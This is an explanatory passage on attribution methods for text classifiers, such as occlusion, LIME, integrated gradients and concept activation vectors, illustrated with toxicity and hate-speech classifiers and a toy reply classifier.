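The deletion score of a word depends on the words around it. In a review that calls a film "not interesting", deleting "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion scores "interesting" as a negative word. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, wanted a score that belongs to the phrase itself. Their Sampling and Occlusion algorithm keeps the phrase and has a language model replace the neighbouring words with plausible alternatives. For each of these versions it runs the classifier twice, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place, and it averages the differences:

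φ(phrase) = (1/K) × Σ over versions [z(version with phrase) − z(version with padding)]

Jin and colleagues used K = 20 versions and resampled ten neighbouring words.

For classifier A, the score depends on what the language model writes. Suppose "I cannot" is next to "I'm sorry" and the language model puts it back in 5 of the 20 versions. The phrase makes no difference in those 5 and lowers the logit by 4 in the other 15, so it scores −3. If the language model restores "I cannot" in 18 versions, the score is only −0.4. This could well happen, because refusals are formulaic and the language model was trained on similar text. If "I cannot" is outside the resampled words, it stays in every version and the score is 0.

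The method therefore reduces the redundancy problem only for nearby words that the sampler varies. When evidence further away already determines the prediction, Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the plain deletion step with Shapley values.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied the algorithm to a BERT classifier trained on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They averaged each word's score over the test posts. The 20 highest-scoring words included slurs, but also "mosques", "jews", "islam" and "muslim". An average over many posts is more informative about the classifier than a single highlight map, in which one odd sentence can decide a word's score.

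### Choices that change the scores

Deletion scores depend on the unit of text deleted. Scoring both apologies as one piece gives A a deletion score of −4, while scoring them separately gives 0 and 0. A difference between the joint score and the sum of the separate scores is a sign of redundancy. Larger units capture such effects but make their source harder to locate. A 30-word comment also contains 465 different unbroken phrases, so someone has to choose which to score. LIME's unit is the distinct word, so if "gay" occurs twice, LIME deletes both occurrences together. Occlusion usually deletes one occurrence and leaves the other, which can mask the effect of the deletion.

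Units smaller than a word can also mislead. The 20 highest-scoring words in Kennedy and colleagues' list also include "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous". These words begin with the same two letters as the slur at the top of the list, and they probably score high because BERT's tokenizer splits them into pieces that share a first token.

Erasing a word from a text shortens the text and shifts the position of every word after it. Replacing the word with BERT's mask token, the token for unknown words, padding, or a vector of zeros keeps the length the same. Another option is to leave the word in place but stop the other tokens from receiving information from it.

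Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared how accurate BERT and RoBERTa remained. Accuracy fell least with masking and with blocking the flow of information. In one comparison, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether LIME could find cues they had planted. The unknown-word token usually worked better than the mask token, and erasing tokens worked worst on average. The researchers suspect that this is because BERT is exposed to unknown words during fine-tuning but never to the mask token. The two studies measured different things, and neither shows that one replacement is neutral for every classifier. It is worth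 computing a score with two replacements and distrusting it if the results disagree.

A map of deletion scores measured in probabilities can make a phrase seem to have little effect in the replies where the classifier is most confident. Suppose a reply contains "I'm sorry" but not "I cannot". In A, "I'm sorry" has a deletion score of −4 in logits whatever the instructions are. In probabilities, its score is −0.12 when the instructions are severe (0.88 − 0.998) and −0.68 when d = 0.5 (0.27 − 0.95).

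The original version of LIME fits a linear formula to probabilities, but the formula can predict values below 0 or above 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two fixes, each with a drawback. Fitting logits instead gives scores that no longer correspond to changes in the probability. Squeezing the formula's output into the range from 0 to 1 gives scores that no longer add up in a simple way. Logits still seem the better choice for testing whether a classifier uses a phrase at all.

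**The number of samples.** The cost of word scores for a 30-word comment varies enormously:

| Method | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31 |
| LIME with 1,000 samples | 1,000 |
| Sampling and Occlusion, 20 versions per word | 1,200 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 1.1 billion |

In practice nobody computes exact Shapley values for a text of this length. Averaging over a random selection of orders gives an estimate, but *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports much more accurate estimates from the regression that KernelSHAP uses, at least for decision trees. Sampled scores vary a little from run to run, so a small score may be noise. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME improved when they increased the number of samples from 100 to 1,000, especially on longer texts, but improved little more with 3,000.

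### Text the classifier has never seen

Deleting half the words of a comment at random rarely leaves grammatical English. The classifier was not trained on such fragments, so its logit may reflect how it happens to treat them rather than what the deleted words contributed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large such an effect can be, though with photographs. They replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on the damaged images reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed was evidently still there, and the first network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

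Hase and colleagues think the usual form of this objection misses the point. For a particular trained classifier, the output clearly changed because someone replaced some words. They think the problem is how readers interpret the scores. Readers take a score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on unfamiliar text the output partly depends on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to rate single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, about which the model has learned nothing, so every deletion score compares the model's output for a word with an arbitrary number.

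How serious this problem is depends on how much text a method deletes. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on BERT classifiers for three tasks, none of them toxicity. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while LIME's random deletion of about half the tokens lowered it by 16 to 26. Part of that loss is legitimate because the deleted words carried information, but the size of the difference suggests that the problem affects occlusion little. It does affect LIME and Shapley values, the methods people use to deal with redundancy.

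One alternative is to fill the gap left by deletion with natural text. Input marginalisation, the best-known version for single words, uses BERT to generate replacements and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this works better than plain deletion. An earlier favourable result came from a test that also replaced words with BERT's predictions, which biased the test towards the method.

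The design is also flawed because when BERT correctly predicts the missing word, it puts the same word back, so the word scores close to zero no matter how the classifier uses it. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, and the word's score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. Across their three tasks, BERT predicted the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time.

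Filling gaps with a language model works worst for stock phrases, because the model is likely to restore them. Suppose the only apology in a severe reply is "I'm sorry", and the model restores it with a probability of 0.95. Averaging the logits over the possible fills then shrinks A's true effect of −4 to −0.2. Filling gaps works somewhat better in LIME, where the alternative is a text with half its words gone. Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier lost when it was retrained without the top-scoring words, and found that filling gaps gave a small but consistent improvement. However, the scores agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important.

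That measurement comes from Hooker and colleagues, who address the problem by removing features and retraining. They delete the highest-scoring features from all the training and test examples, train a new classifier on the altered training examples, and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new classifier was trained on altered examples, a fall must come from lost information. But the procedure was meant for comparing explanation methods, and it has a serious limit as a test of one phrase. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained classifier is not the one that needed explaining. If a developer deletes "I'm sorry" from every training reply and retrains, the outcome is the same whether the original classifier was A or B.

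Redundancy is a problem here too, because accuracy may not fall until every feature that carries the same information is gone. Li and colleagues saw this in word vectors of 50 numbers each, where one number dominated almost all their tasks. When they removed it and retrained, another became dominant, and removing both still did not reduce performance. Similarly, Khani and Liang found that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported that the remove-and-retrain benchmark persistently favours blurry attribution maps, which weakens it even for its original purpose.

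Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on each example along with a copy that has the same label but is missing 50% to 95% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average over six data sets, while accuracy on texts with deletions rose by up to 22.9 points. Explanations also changed. On one data set, removing the most influential words found by a random search lowered an ordinary classifier's confidence by 56 points and lowered the confidence of a classifier trained with deletions by 32 points. Some of the larger fall probably occurred because texts with deletions were unfamiliar to the ordinary classifier, although the two classifiers may also rely on different words.

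This reply is the most convincing, but it helps only people who train their own classifier, and Hase and colleagues do not claim that it removes every influence of chance. Keeping the original label can also cause a problem for toxicity classifiers. If the deletions remove the abuse from a comment about Muslims but leave the word "Muslims", the copy is still labeled toxic, which reinforces the correlation that developers want the classifier to ignore.

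None of this is needed when a deletion leaves normal text, as when "I am a gay man" becomes "I am a man". Similarly, if a reply opens with "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that" and then gives instructions, deleting the opening sentence leaves an ordinary harmful reply. This removes both apologies at once, so A's logit rises by the full 4. One such deletion is easier to trust than a thousand random ones, but someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on that sentence.

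## Scoring features by gradients

Deletion reveals the effect of "I'm sorry" only if someone suspects the phrase beforehand or deletes every piece of the text in turn. Gradient methods score all the tokens at once and leave the text intact. They require access to the network's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a service like Perspective API, which returns only a score.

### What the gradient of the logit measures

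A network receives each token as a vector, and the numbers in a vector, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. The gradient of the logit with respect to one of these numbers is the rate at which the logit changes when that number rises and everything else stays fixed:

∂z/∂x ≈ [z(x + ε) − z(x)] / ε, for a very small ε

If the gradient is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, computes all these gradients in one backward pass through the network.

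Classifier A takes three plain numbers instead of vectors, so its gradients are short:

∂z/∂d = 6, ∂z/∂s = −4(1 − c), ∂z/∂c = −4(1 − s)

For the reply with severe instructions and both apologies (d = s = c = 1), the scores are 6, 0 and 0. "I'm sorry" gets 0 because the effect is saturated, meaning that "I cannot" already produces all of it. Deleting one piece at a time gave the same three scores. They match because A's formula is linear in each feature separately, so the slope exactly predicts the effect of a deletion. A real encoder is not linear in this way, so the two methods can give different scores.

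The gradient can also be zero for a feature whose deletion would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet setting *x* to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. An extreme insult could likewise score zero if making it slightly stronger or weaker would not change the logit.

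Gradients of the probability shrink where the classifier is confident, a drawback they share with deletion scores measured in probabilities. They equal the gradients of the logit times p(1 − p), which is 0.105 at a logit of 2 and 0.0025 at a logit of 6. This factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change the ranking within the text.

### From a vector to one number

In BERT, a token's gradient is a list of 768 numbers, but a highlight map uses one number per token. The table shows four common ways to reduce the list to one number, using an invented token whose vector is (1, 2). The last column shows the results with the gradient's sign flipped, as if the token had the opposite effect on the logit.

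| Score | Calculation | Gradient (3, −4) | Gradient (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the numbers | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values | 7 | 7 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | multiply by the token's vector and add up | −5 | 5 |

The two norms are the same in both columns. The L2 norm is the steepest rate at which the logit can rise as the token's vector moves. Moving the vector the opposite way lowers the logit just as steeply, so a large norm shows that the token matters but not whether it pushes towards "toxic" or away from it. In a reply where A's only apology is "I'm sorry", the gradients for the severe instructions and the apology are 6 and −4. Their norms are 6 and 4, so a map of the norms would give both the same colour. Bastings and colleagues mention that some researchers consider the L2 norm unsuitable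 for this reason. The missing sign matters less if we only want to know whether the classifier uses the phrase.

Norms also make it easy to score a phrase of several tokens, because L1 norms and squared L2 norms can be added up over the tokens (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*).

The sign of the mean is hard to interpret because it describes the effect of raising all 768 numbers by the same amount, which corresponds to no particular change of wording. Gradient × input has a clearer meaning. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input is set to zero. It therefore estimates the deletion score for replacing the token with a vector of zeros, without running the classifier again. The estimate is good only if the logit changes almost linearly as the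 input goes to zero.

In transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and current language models, it often does not. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, blame two components, the attention mechanism and LayerNorm, a step that rescales numbers to a standard spread. For LayerNorm they prove that

sum of scores before the step = ε / (ε + variance) × sum of scores after it

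where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, only 0.001% of the total survives. The reason is that LayerNorm cancels any overall change of scale: if all its inputs shrink by 1%, its output stays almost the same. The gradient therefore registers almost no effect from moving all the inputs towards zero together. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel, whatever the logit is.

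### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the classifier at a single point, which may lie on a flat stretch. Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way to that point from a reference input, the "empty" text. Let *x* be all the numbers in the text's token vectors and *x′* the corresponding numbers in the reference. The straight path between them is

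x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

Along this path, each number changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the logit changes at the rate

dz/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

z(x) − z(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xᵢ dα

with the gradient inside the integral taken at x(α). Each term of the sum is the score of one number, and a token's score is the total over its numbers.

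For A, the path from the all-zero reference to the reply with everything in it is d = s = c = α. The scores are:

- instructions: ∫₀¹ 6 dα = 6
- "I'm sorry": ∫₀¹ −4(1 − α) dα = −4 × (1 − ½) = −2
- "I cannot": the same integral, −2

The gradient for "I'm sorry" is −4 at the start of the path, because "I cannot" is absent too. It rises to 0 by the end, and its average is −2. The method also works on the flat example above. The gradient there is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

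BERT's formula is too complicated to integrate by hand, so software averages the gradients at *m* evenly spaced points, α = 1/m, 2/m, and so on up to 1. "I'm sorry" then gets −2(1 − 1/m), which is −1.5 for 4 steps, −1.9 for 20 and −1.98 for 100. The error is easy to detect because the scores should add up to the change in the logit. With 4 steps, the three scores add up to 3, but the logit changes by only 2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it doesn't match closely enough.

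The choice of reference input is harder to check. Sundararajan and colleagues want the reference to produce a neutral prediction and contain no signal. For text, they recommend all-zero vectors because, they argue, training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, though they acknowledge that no real text corresponds to this input. The tokens that stand in for deleted words, such as the mask token, can also serve as the reference. On BERT, Bastings and colleagues found planted cues no more often with the all-zero reference than with gradient × input, and the mask token usually did better.

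The reference also determines what the scores explain. If the reference blanks out "I'm sorry" but keeps "I cannot", then *c* is 1 along the whole path, so the gradient for "I'm sorry" is always 0. Its score is therefore also 0, and the redundancy problem returns. If a real classifier gives its reference input a logit of −3, the scores for a text with a logit of 2 add up to 5, which is the text's distance from the reference rather than from the cut-off at zero.

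The points along the path are not texts either. Halfway along, A receives *s* = *c* = 0.5, half of each apology. Suppose a developer replaces *s* with *s*² in A's formula. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every possible reply keeps the same logit. But the integrated gradients for the two apologies change from −2 and −2 to −1.33 and −2.67, because the two formulas differ on half-apologies, which never occur. Shapley values stay at −2 and −2 because they only compare replies with a phrase present or absent. Some of those replies would be unnatural too.

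### Completeness and linearity

Integrated gradients and Shapley values share two exact properties, which Bilodeau and colleagues define. Writing φⱼ for the score of feature *j*, **completeness** means that the scores sum to the change in output:

Σⱼ φⱼ = z(x) − z(x′)

If the method uses many reference inputs, their average logit replaces z(x′). The plain gradient isn't complete, because its scores for A add up to 6 but the logit changes by 2.

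**Linearity** concerns features that act separately. If the logit is a sum in which each feature has its own term,

z(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

then φⱼ is the score that feature *j* would get if fⱼ were the whole classifier. Combined with completeness, this forces φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ), so every method with both properties gives the same scores. For classifier B, these are 6, 0 and 0.

The apologies in A interact, so there is more than one way to score them. Sundararajan and colleagues state a broader version of linearity, which covers weighted sums of any two functions. This version and the rule that a feature the function ignores scores zero together imply that the instructions must score 6 and the two phrases' scores must add up to −4. Nothing so far requires an equal split. A path that first adds all of "I'm sorry" and then all of "I cannot" gives them −4 and 0, and these scores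 are also complete and linear.

The equal split comes from symmetry, the requirement that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Integrated gradients satisfy it by following the diagonal path, and Shapley values by averaging over all the paths that add one feature at a time. The two methods can give different scores. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients from zero give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while Shapley values give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

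As with Shapley values, a score of −2 for "I'm sorry" doesn't predict what deleting the phrase will do. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods.

### Attention weights and propagation scores

**Attention weights** are the proportions in which each token's vector takes in information from the others. The classifier already computes them, so using them takes little extra computation. Researchers turn them into scores by averaging the weights in the last layer, or by multiplying the weights of successive layers together, a method called attention rollout. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) cites two 2019 critiques, by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, for the view that the weights alone are insufficient and misleading as explanations. One problem is that each weight multiplies a vector whose length also matters.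 A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. The weights also leave out the layers' other components and the final step that produces the logit. Since they are never negative, they can't show whether a word counts for or against "toxic". They are part of the classifier's computation, though, and may help find words worth testing.

**DeepLIFT**, described in *Not Just a Black Box* and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), runs the network on both the text and a reference input. It then works backwards from the difference in output, replacing each gradient with a ratio of differences, Δoutput/Δinput. In the flat example, the ratio between x = 0 and x = 2 is 1/2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1, even though the gradient is zero. The scores are complete, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that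 they depend on how the network is built, not only on what it computes. They give two small networks that both compute max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) when the inputs are not negative. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, DeepLIFT gives the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network but 2 and −1 in the other, because the networks subtract the 1 at different points. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

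**DecompX** works forwards through the network. It splits every token's vector into parts, one for each input word, and carries them through all the layers without mixing them. The output layer then turns the parts into a signed score for each word, and the scores add up to the logit. Where a step in the network is not linear, DecompX replaces it with a straight line through zero that matches the step's actual output for that input. For example, suppose a step outputs zero for any negative input, and an insult contributes 2 to its input while an apology contributes −3. The total is −1, so the line is flat and both words get 0 at that step, although without the apology the step would have output 2. DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't count a word's effect on how much attention another word gets. In masking tests on HateXplain, its scores still identified influential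 words better than integrated gradients did.

### Large language models as classifiers

For a prompted classifier, the logit is z_yes − z_no, so its gradient is the gradient of z_yes minus the gradient of z_no. The instruction and the question also get scores because they are part of the input. A complete method divides the logit among the whole input, so a map that shows only the message being judged omits part of the total.

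Work since 2025 suggests that a method that works on BERT may fail on a large language model. Arras and colleagues tested models on choosing between a singular and a plural verb, and scored the tokens to explain the difference between the two verbs' logits. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On BERT, the smaller model, the gradient norm ranked the subject that high in 78% of sentences, compared with 8% for random scores. On a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters, the figures were 28% and 24%.

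AttnLRP, a propagation method from 2024, reached 88% on the same Llama model. It builds on a fix by Ali and colleagues, who treat LayerNorm's scaling factor and the attention weights as constants and then compute gradient × input. AttnLRP keeps the scaling factor constant but also propagates credit through the attention weights. A different method did better on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families.

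*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied toxicity directly, with prompts that asked for a yes or no answer. It compared an identity term's score with the change in the predicted probability when another group's term replaced it. On Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, L2 norms tracked this change well and means did much worse. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the Llama result. Arras and colleagues ranked the tokens within one sentence, while Wang and colleagues compared the scores of identity terms across many texts. A norm too noisy for the first task may still be informative in the second. If the scores came from gradients of probabilities, the factor p(1 − p) may also have helped, because it makes both the scores and the effects of swapping terms larger in borderline texts.

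Computing time and memory matter more at this size. Wang and colleagues took 0.24 seconds per comment to compute plain gradients on Qwen3-4B, 1.8 seconds for integrated gradients and 4.2 seconds for occlusion. Integrated gradients also used about 102 gigabytes of GPU memory, five times as much as plain gradients. Neither study computed scores for a model with more than eight billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues left out models that reason in writing before they answer, such as the one OpenAI uses to check content against a policy, because the scores went mainly to the reasoning rather than to the text being judged. The model selects each word of its reasoning from a list of possible tokens, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass back through that selection. If "I'm sorry" in a reply leads the model to write "this is a refusal", and those words lead it to answer "no", the gradient assigns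 the score to the model's sentence and not to the apology that prompted it.

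## Necessary and sufficient features, from words to concepts

When an explanation gives each word a single attribution score, a high score for "Muslims" could mean either that the classifier would not have flagged the comment without the word or that it flags almost any comment containing it. The first can be correct, since some comments are hateful only because of whom they target, but the second is a fault.

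### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a prediction if the prediction changes without it. It is sufficient if keeping it preserves the prediction even when the rest of the text changes. Here, necessity and sufficiency describe how a feature affects the classifier's output, whereas Joshi and colleagues used them to describe how it affects a text's correct label.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, define both as probabilities over texts similar to the one in question:

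- necessity = P(replacing the feature changes the prediction), among texts that have the feature and get the prediction
- sufficiency = P(inserting the feature produces the prediction), among texts that lack the feature and get the opposite prediction

Classifier A passes the milder chatbot reply (d = 0.5) with both apologies, giving it a logit of −1. Deleting either "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" leaves the logit at −1, so neither phrase is necessary. But either phrase is sufficient, because adding it to the same reply without apologies lowers the logit from 3 to −1, and A passes the reply. If the reply contains severe instructions, adding either phrase lowers the logit from 6 to 2, and A still flags it. If harmful replies without apologies have values of *d* spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding "I'm sorry" makes A pass two thirds of them, so the phrase's sufficiency for "non-toxic" is 0.67.

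A deletion score measures how necessary a feature is to the logit, which can change without changing the prediction. In a severe reply with one apology, the apology has a deletion score of −4, but deleting it raises the logit from 2 to 6, so the prediction stays the same. Shapley values mix necessity and sufficiency because they average the effect of "I'm sorry" over texts with and without "I cannot".

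Necessity also depends on what else an edit removes. Ravuru and Srivastava found that all ten of their cues in Civil Comments affected BERT when an edit removed the cue along with any others in the same comment, but nine did when the edit removed the cue alone.

### Identity terms in hate speech classifiers

In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a hate speech classifier, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, since naming women is harmless. Balkır and colleagues estimate both scores for each word as follows:

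1. Mask random sets of words. The sets always include the word in question when measuring necessity, and never include it when measuring sufficiency.
2. Have a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens.
3. Run the classifier on the results, about 100 versions per word for each score.
4. For necessity, take the weighted share of versions in which the prediction changes. For sufficiency, take the weighted share in which it stays the same, relative to a baseline.

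When measuring necessity, a version with *k* replaced words gets a weight of 1/k, because the credit for the change is split among those words. When measuring sufficiency in a text of *n* words, the weight is 1/(n − k), because the credit is split among the words that were kept.

Replacing words in groups partly solves the redundancy problem. Suppose only the two apologies in A's milder reply can change. Replacing "I'm sorry" alone (weight 1) doesn't change the prediction, but replacing both apologies (weight ½) does. The necessity of "I'm sorry" is then ½ ÷ 1½, or 0.33, instead of 0.

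The language model was a version of GPT-2 that Balkır and colleagues fine-tuned on about 130,000 comments labelled as neutral. A model trained on all comments might surround "Muslims" with abuse, which the classifier would correctly flag, making it seem as if the word alone were sufficient for a toxic label. Balkır and colleagues had also tried BERT, but it kept producing the same few common words.

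They then trained six BERT classifiers, two on each of three data sets (the Founta and Davidson tweets and the Vidgen Reddit posts). In each pair, one classifier was trained with labels for hate speech and the other with labels for abuse in general. They scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in 120 openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a test suite built from hand-written templates. Separately, they counted how often each classifier flagged HateCheck sentences that are not hate speech.

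| Training data and labels | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless mentions of Muslims flagged | Necessity of "Muslims" | Abuse of individuals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 78% | 0.89 | 15% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 78% | 0.65 | 72% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 78% | 0.91 | 18% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 22% | 0.83 | 28% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 82% | 0.97 | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 96% | 0.82 | 61% |

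Classifiers that gave an identity term high sufficiency in hateful sentences also tended to flag harmless sentences containing it, such as "I live with two Muslims". For "women", the three classifiers that gave the word a sufficiency of 0.34 or less flagged 2% of harmless mentions, while the three that gave it 0.43 or more flagged 31% to 42%.

Classifiers with low necessity should make a different error, flagging abusive wording whatever its target, but the evidence for this is weaker. "You make me sick" is abuse but not hate speech, so flagging it is correct for classifiers trained on abuse labels. Complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", are a fairer test. The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest necessity for both groups, flagged 37% of these, and the Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest, flagged none. But the Vidgen abuse classifier also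 flagged none, even though its necessity was only 0.82 for both groups.

Single scores did not reflect some of these differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" similar average scores in the Founta abuse classifier (0.39) and the Davidson abuse classifier (0.37), although the Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless mentions and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. LIME gave the word an average score slightly below zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78% of harmless mentions.

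Balkır and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute because it puts mask tokens in the gaps. Sufficiency scores hardly changed, but necessity scores fell, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. The differences between classifiers stayed much the same, so masking may be good enough for choosing which words to examine more closely.

### Concept activation vectors

Some cues are not tied to particular words. Hundreds of adjectives can express disgust, and each may be too rare to stand out in a list of word scores. Similarly, Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline cannot detect topic or style, because it writes every cue as a rule that a program can check.

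Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, treat such a cue as a direction inside the network:

1. Collect texts that express the concept and texts that do not.
2. Run them through the classifier and record the vector *h* that each produces at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector *v*.
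4. For other texts, calculate how fast the logit rises as *h* moves a tiny distance along *v*: S = ∇z(h) · v.
5. Count the share of texts in which *S* is positive. Repeat with vectors from other samples of the examples, and compare the results with those for vectors built from random texts.

Classifier A has no inner layers, but we can use its three inputs as *h*. An "apology" vector pointing equally along *s* and *c* is (0, 0.71, 0.71). In a reply with neither phrase, A's gradient is (6, −4, −4), so S = −5.7. In a reply with both, the gradient is (6, 0, 0) and S = 0, because the effect is saturated. The result therefore depends on which texts are chosen in step 4. If most of these texts lack the concept, the test measures the effect of adding it, which is closer to sufficiency than to necessity.

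The vector itself may be poor. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), on the automatic marking of second-language speech, treats a vector as uninformative if the linear classifier in step 3 does no better than chance. It counts a concept as a sign of bias only if the classifier can recover the concept and the concept aligns with the score. Recovering a concept shows only that the network encodes it, and many networks encode information they never use. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) adds that the vector can depend strongly on the non-concept examples, which researchers choose rather arbitrarily.

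### Sentiment and negative emotion

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, tested a public RoBERTa classifier trained on Civil Comments. The classifier's developers had already tried to reduce its bias against identity groups. The concepts were five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, each defined by 100 adjectives in the sentence "They are ___." Each vector was the average of 50 such sentences, so step 3 did not need a linear classifier. The test used 100 vectors per concept and 1,000 random tweets.

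The classifier responded sensibly to sentiment. Moving towards very negative sentiment raised the logit for "toxic" in 87% of cases, and moving towards negative sentiment raised it in 47%. Moving towards neutral or positive sentiment never raised it.

The pattern changed when a group's name replaced "They". For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the classifier stayed sensitive even when the adjective was very positive, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would tend to make the classifier rate it as more toxic. For disabled people, the classifier was not sensitive even to very negative adjectives. A ranking of single words could have revealed the excess weight on some identity terms, but it would be unlikely to reveal that the classifier failed to respond to insults against disabled people.

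A badly chosen set of example sentences can get a concept score near zero even though the sentences affect the classifier. In one check, Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed very negative and very positive sentences into a single incoherent concept. Adding these sentences to tweets raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.11 on average, almost as much as adding negative ones (0.12). But the concept score was 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the negative sentences. They count the low score in the method's favour, because the method picks out concepts that the classifier has learned as a unit.

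A year later, in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) turned to negative emotion, which is relevant to abuse but is not enough to establish it. A classifier has what they call "false global sufficiency" to the extent that it flags texts containing the concept regardless of context. This differs from relying on an ordinary spurious feature because the classifier should use the concept, but should also consider its context.

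They compared three public RoBERTa classifiers, trained on Jigsaw data, Civil Comments and a collection of tweets called TweetEval. One test used 140 hateful HateCheck sentences of the form "[group] are disgusting" and 140 that denounce such remarks, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." The researchers measured accuracy at every cut-off from 0 to 1 and took the area under the resulting curve:

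false sufficiency = 1 − area

A classifier that separates the two kinds of sentence perfectly at every cut-off scores 0. One that gives both kinds the same range of probabilities is right half the time at every cut-off and scores 0.5.

The other test used concept vectors and needed no labelled sentences. It counted how often *S* is positive and also measured the concept's strength by adding up the positive values of *S* and dividing by the number of texts. The strength measure was necessary because the count was 100% for both the Jigsaw and the TweetEval classifier. The researchers then repeated both tests for each of four emotions: disgust, anger, sadness and fear. This time the labelled sentences were about groups such as doctors and football players, while the concept vectors came from sentences like "They are ___", which name no group.

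| Measure | Jigsaw | Civil Comments | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sufficiency, negative emotion about protected groups | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Concept strength, same concept | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| False sufficiency, anger about other groups | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Concept strength, anger with no group named | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

On the protected groups, TweetEval scores 0.50, which is what a classifier would get if it could not tell abuse from a protest against abuse. TweetEval is also the worst by concept strength, and Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two tests give similar insights.

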